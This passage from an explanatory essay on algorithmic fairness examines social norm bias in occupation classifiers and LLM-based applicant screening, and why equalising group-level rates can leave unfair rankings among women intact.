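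Their second example uses about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The admission rates for women and men were within one percentage point of each other, so the researchers created discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining information revealed little about gender, since a model that used it to predict gender reached an AUROC of only 0.59. Even so, the correction reversed decisions according to how typical of men or women an applicant's profile was. It turned 43 admissions in the test data into rejections. Five of these applicants were women, all with profiles more typical of men.

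Lipton and colleagues recommend separate cut-offs because these preserve what they call "rational ordering". They prove that separate cut-offs are also the most accurate way to equalise selection rates. Once the share to select from each group is fixed, any other rule replaces some of the people most likely to qualify with people less likely to qualify. In the admissions data, women's admission rate was 71.4% of men's without a correction. The training-time method could raise this to at most 77.6%. Separate cut-offs reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and nearly 100% with less than a 1% loss of accuracy.

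So separate cut-offs appeal to Lipton and colleagues because they keep the original ranking within each group, but for the same reason they do nothing to reduce social norm bias. The disagreement is about whether that ranking should be kept. In the hair example it should, because the simulated employers considered only experience. *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* (2023) makes the same assumption about real data, treating the scores of an uncorrected model as the fairest way to compare members of one group.

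Kim, Yu and Kim (2023), in *Within-group fairness*, also assume that the training data contain no historical bias among members of the same group, though they accept that this assumption needs more debate. They measured how much training-time corrections change the ranking within groups. In census data on income, a correction that nearly equalised the rates of favourable predictions gave 350 members of the disadvantaged group a favourable prediction and took it away from 13. In data on criminal defendants, a correction that equalised average scores changed the order much more. By their formula, about 56% of pairs within a group stayed in the same order, compared with 50% for random scores.

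*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) defends keeping the original order within each group even where the labels are unfair, on the grounds that someone who does better than another member of the same group under the same unfair conditions should also do better without them. Social norm bias challenges this reasoning, because two female surgeons don't face the same conditions if the classifier gives one of them a lower score for her wording.

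Cheng and colleagues only partly answer Lipton's objection. They show that the uncorrected ranking already correlates with gendered wording, although job vocabulary explains some of the correlation. This weakens the case for preserving the ranking regardless of the consequences.

But a lower $\rho$ doesn't necessarily mean that a correction made the ranking fairer. The mechanism that Lipton and colleagues describe would reward feminine wording in male-dominated occupations and masculine wording in female-dominated ones, and both effects lower $\rho$. These rewards offset an existing penalty, but if they are too large, they create a new one in the opposite direction. $\rho$ stayed positive under every method, so none reversed the overall pattern, though a correction could still overshoot in a single occupation.

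Even an $r_c$ of zero could result from two errors that cancel out. One surgeon may lose points for writing "empowerment" while another gains points for mentioning her sister, and neither word is evidence about surgery. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how the women should rank, which the data don't show. Every woman in $r_c$ for surgeons is a surgeon, so a perfect classifier would give all of them the same score. This also limits how far Lipton's argument applies to biographies. An admissions committee has reason to rank applicants by how likely they are to qualify, but among women who are all surgeons, the ranking reflects only how easily the classifier identifies them.

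## What does the finding imply for claims that a system has been debiased?

Suppose a company claims to have debiased its occupation classifier because women and men now have the same true positive rate in every occupation. Separate cut-offs for women and men can equalize these rates while leaving all the social norm bias in place. The company can therefore say that its classifier misses women and men equally often, but it hasn't measured whether a woman's chances still depend on how feminine her biography sounds.

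This part of the argument shows only that a corrected classifier with equal rates could still favour some women over others. Showing that a particular classifier does so requires measurement, for instance with $r_c$. Calling the result unfair also requires a premise about what counts as fair.

Cheng and colleagues also worry that a "fair" algorithm may hide the harm as well as continue it. A company that believes it has solved the problem has less reason to look for any remaining bias. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about how organisations behave, and the paper studies only classifiers.

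### Should occupation scores have any link to gender norms?

Cheng and colleagues explicitly assume that a fair occupation classifier would have no association with inferred gender norms, because "career prospects should not depend on gender".

The reason Cheng et al. give doesn't fully support the premise. They accept that a classifier may use the slightly masculine word "computer" to identify software engineers, which implies that some association with gender norms is compatible with career prospects that don't depend on gender.

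A narrower premise, that wording unrelated to the job shouldn't affect the score, is easier to defend. Under this premise, a classifier shouldn't mark surgeons down for writing "empowerment", but it may still use words that are relevant to the job, such as "computer".

But the narrower premise may be too lenient. If most male software engineers wrote about computers and many female ones wrote about accessibility, both words would be evidence of the job. A classifier trained mostly on men's biographies would learn the first word but might barely learn the second. It would then miss women who describe the same job in other terms, even though every word it relied on was relevant. Whether this counts as discrimination or as a weakness in the training data is partly a matter of definition, but either way, those women may never see the job advertisement.

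### What fairness claims rest on now

Researchers still use Bias in Bios to test debiasing methods, and some recent papers report only accuracy and comparisons between women and men. One is *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a debiasing method for large language models. The method first searches for words that push a model's predictions strongly towards one group, such as "gentle" and "nurturing" for gender. It then estimates which neurons just before the model's output contribute most to the skew, and fixes those neurons at a constant value. It requires no retraining or change to the user's prompt.

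Lin and colleagues tested the method by asking models to predict occupations from biographies. With Llama-3.2, a small model from Meta, one version of the method cut the root mean square gap from 25.6 percentage points to 10.5 and raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.0%. That is a substantial improvement in how the model treats women compared with men. They also report the average gap and the accuracy for each gender. None of these five figures would change if the model recognised different women but the same number in each occupation.

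The method may well reduce social norm bias, because it targets neurons that link words like "nurturing" to gender. But other wording, such as the name of a women's college, could still lower a surgeon's score. The researchers would have to compare women with one another to find out.

A second example concerns the choice between existing classifiers. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) consider an organisation that has several models and wants to learn which is best while it uses them. They give each model $a$ a utility:

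$$U_a = \rho_a - \lambda g_a - c_a$$

Here $\rho_a$ is the model's accuracy, $g_a$ is its gap between groups and $c_a$ is the cost of using it. The organisation chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much accuracy it would give up for a smaller gap.

Kher and colleagues used 30,000 biographies from Bias in Bios to select among sixteen open language models. They measured the gap between how often a model assigns each occupation to women and to men, regardless of their actual occupations. Even a perfect classifier would show a gap, because the women and men in the dataset have different occupations.

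The formula gives the same utility to models that differ only in how they treat women relative to one another. If $\lambda$ is 1, two models that cost nothing to use and each have an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.10 both have a utility of 0.65, even if $r_c$ for surgeons is 0 in one and −0.6 in the other.

Cheng and colleagues want people to consider social norm bias when they make this kind of choice. They suggest that it may justify retraining a classifier, even though adjusting its cut-offs is cheaper. The choice is still hard, because in their results adversarial training reduced social norm bias the most but left large gaps between women and men. An organisation could add a penalty for $r_c$ to the utility formula, but it would then have to decide how much to weight each kind of unfairness.

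Companies and regulators also compare groups. According to Cheng and colleagues, LinkedIn corrected its candidate recommendations to make them demographically representative of the wider pool, in a service affecting more than 600 million people. Suppose 30% of a pool are women and a recruiter sees ten candidates, so three places go to women. If the system fills these places with the three highest-scoring women, any social norm bias in the original scores still affects which women the recruiter sees.

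US regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a hiring process is suspect if a protected group's selection rate is less than 80% of the majority group's rate. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) include this rule in an audit they recommend for recruitment software. A system that selects 50 of 100 men and 4 of 10 women just passes, whichever four women it selects, because 40% is four-fifths of 50%.

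### Tests that look inside a group

Other fairness tests do check for problems within groups, but they don't all detect the same one. In a hypothetical example, 200 women have biographies that mention an operating theatre, half with masculine wording and half with feminine wording. The classifier classifies anyone who scores at least 0.5 as a surgeon.

| | Masculine wording | Feminine wording |
|---|---|---|
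| Women | 100 | 100 |
| Surgeons among them | 80 | 40 |
| Score given to each woman | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Surgeons recognised | 80 | 0 |

The classifier recognises 80 of the 120 female surgeons, or 67%. If it also recognises 67% of the male surgeons, the gap is zero.

Subgroup fairness requires a statistic to be similar across many smaller groups, including ones that nobody has labelled in advance. This classifier would fail a test of true positive rates if the subgroups were divided by wording, because the rate is 100% for surgeons with masculine wording and 0% for those with feminine wording. A norm scorer could define such subgroups, for example by separating women who score above 0.5 for femininity from those who score below. Comparing true positive rates would still miss differences between women on the same side of the cut-off, which $r_c$ can detect.

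Multicalibration requires scores to be accurate as probabilities within each subgroup. If a classifier gives a score of 0.4 to a set of women whose biographies use feminine wording, about 40% of them should be surgeons. The invented classifier meets this requirement exactly, even though $r_c$ among its 120 surgeons is −1.

The classifier's scores can be defended as correct estimates because, given the words available, the women whose biographies use feminine wording are less likely to be surgeons. But all the harm from the weak evidence falls on the 40 surgeons among these women, which is unfair under a premise that rules out any association with gender norms. Better evidence, such as a job title in a separate field of every biography, would remove the conflict because the classifier wouldn't need to guess from the wording.

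Under counterfactual fairness, a woman's score must be the same as it would have been if she were a man, with any changes that would have followed. Her biography might then name a different college or describe her work differently. This test could catch a classifier that uses such details as stand-ins for gender. But it requires a causal model of how gender affects what people write, and Cheng and colleagues point out that such models are rarely available. Their norm scorer is a substitute that learns which words go with which pronoun, but not what causes the association.

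A low $r_c$ wouldn't justify calling a system debiased either. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of bias can remain after social norm bias is gone.

They also expect the problem could arise outside hiring. Suppose a lender's algorithm overestimates the risk that members of some group will default on a loan. A correction might equalise a statistic between this group and everyone else, yet still penalise the members who conform most closely to the group's norms, just as women whose biographies use feminine wording lose out in male-dominated occupations. The researchers suggest that their approach could also work with images and records of behaviour, but they tested it only on biographies.

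### Language models that screen applicants

Employers now use large language models to score and rank applicants. A test for social norm bias in these models would have to compare women with similar qualifications whose applications differ in how closely they match gender norms, which most hiring experiments do not do.

The most common test design changes the applicant's name. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and 58.9% when the CVs also stated the candidate's gender. The preference for women was stronger in occupations with more women (correlation 0.48).

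This resembles the pattern across occupations that Cheng and colleagues found, but it is a difference between women and men. Rozado had language models write the CVs without gender cues and presented each CV under both a man's and a woman's name. The wording was therefore unrelated to gender, so the experiment can't test whether a model prefers some women to others because of gendered wording in their CVs.

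The experiment shows how much a claim of fairness can depend on the task. When the models rated one CV at a time, the difference between women and men was negligible. A vendor could cite that result as evidence of fairness even though the same models favoured women in direct comparisons. Rozado notes that some companies already advertise "bias-free evaluations".

The models also chose women and men equally often when Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and alternated which label stood for which gender. Nothing else in the CVs indicated gender, so this result was inevitable. In real applications, the wording often indicates the applicant's gender even without a name.

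Applicants may not choose that wording themselves. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write German résumés from 30 anonymous profiles, each paired with 40 names. They then removed the names and neutralised grammatical gender, so that the words for a male and a female consultant became the same. A simple classifier still correctly identified whether the name had been a man's or a woman's for 82.5% of résumés from ChatGPT, 87.7% from Gemini and 67.0% from a model in the Qwen family.

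The most reliable clue to an applicant's gender was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral German word for a skilled worker, which the models used more often for women. Leininger and colleagues found no consistent difference across models in the use of stereotypically masculine and feminine words. A norm scorer trained on these résumés would score "Fachkraft" as feminine, though few readers would think of it that way. Cheng and colleagues treat wording as part of how a person expresses gender, but that interpretation fails if a language model used the word because of the applicant's name. The German study didn't test whether such words affect hiring.

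Kitahara and Yamaguchi kept the candidate constant and changed the job advertisement. They wrote twenty advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and twenty with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Six small language models then rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The profile gave the candidate's gender and almost nothing else.

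Women's average score was 6.72 for the competitive advertisements and 7.53 for the collaborative ones. Men's scores were 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result is consistent with the "lack of fit" idea from psychology, because the models recommended women less strongly for jobs described in stereotypically masculine terms. But all the women had the same profile, so there were no differences among them that could produce social norm bias.

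Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that the explicit demographic label is the main cause of the bias they found. They tested this by removing the candidate's race, not gender, while the models were playing job seekers. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether gendered wording would matter in an application that never states the applicant's gender.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, come closer to the question because they varied the applicant's own text. They started with 100 résumés written for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, with the same qualifications but different languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. These details suggested one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. A "male" résumé might mention a robotics club or building custom PCs, and a "female" one might mention baking pastries. The résumés gave no names or pronouns,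 but language models could usually infer the intended gender.

When 18 models scored the résumés one at a time, the "male" versions ranked higher than the "female" ones in all four ethnic groups. In head-to-head comparisons with a version that had no such details, the "male" résumés did better for Chinese and Caucasian applicants but worse for Indian and Malay ones. These rankings don't show the size of the effects, which were fairly small. In the one-at-a-time test, Tan and colleagues measured how often each of the eight groups had a résumé with the top score for a job, and the best and worst groups differed by an average of 6 to 7 percentage points. Ethnicity accounted for more of the ordering than gender did.

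The study doesn't hold gender fixed, so it isn't a direct test of social norm bias. But it implies that removing names from applications can't prevent equally qualified women from being scored differently. The model uses only the text, so a woman who lists building PCs gets the score of a "male" résumé, and one who lists baking gets the score of a "female" one.

Some of the difference may be legitimate, since a robotics club can be evidence of technical skill. Tan and colleagues doubt that this explains all of it, because the groups ranked in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. If the same holds for gender, the models favour masculine cues across occupations, whereas social norm bias reverses direction in female-dominated ones. But the order depends mostly on ethnicity, so it could stay similar even if the smaller gender differences changed. The study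 also doesn't show how the models would respond to the same hobbies under a woman's name, where building PCs might count in her favour or as a departure from what the model associates with women.
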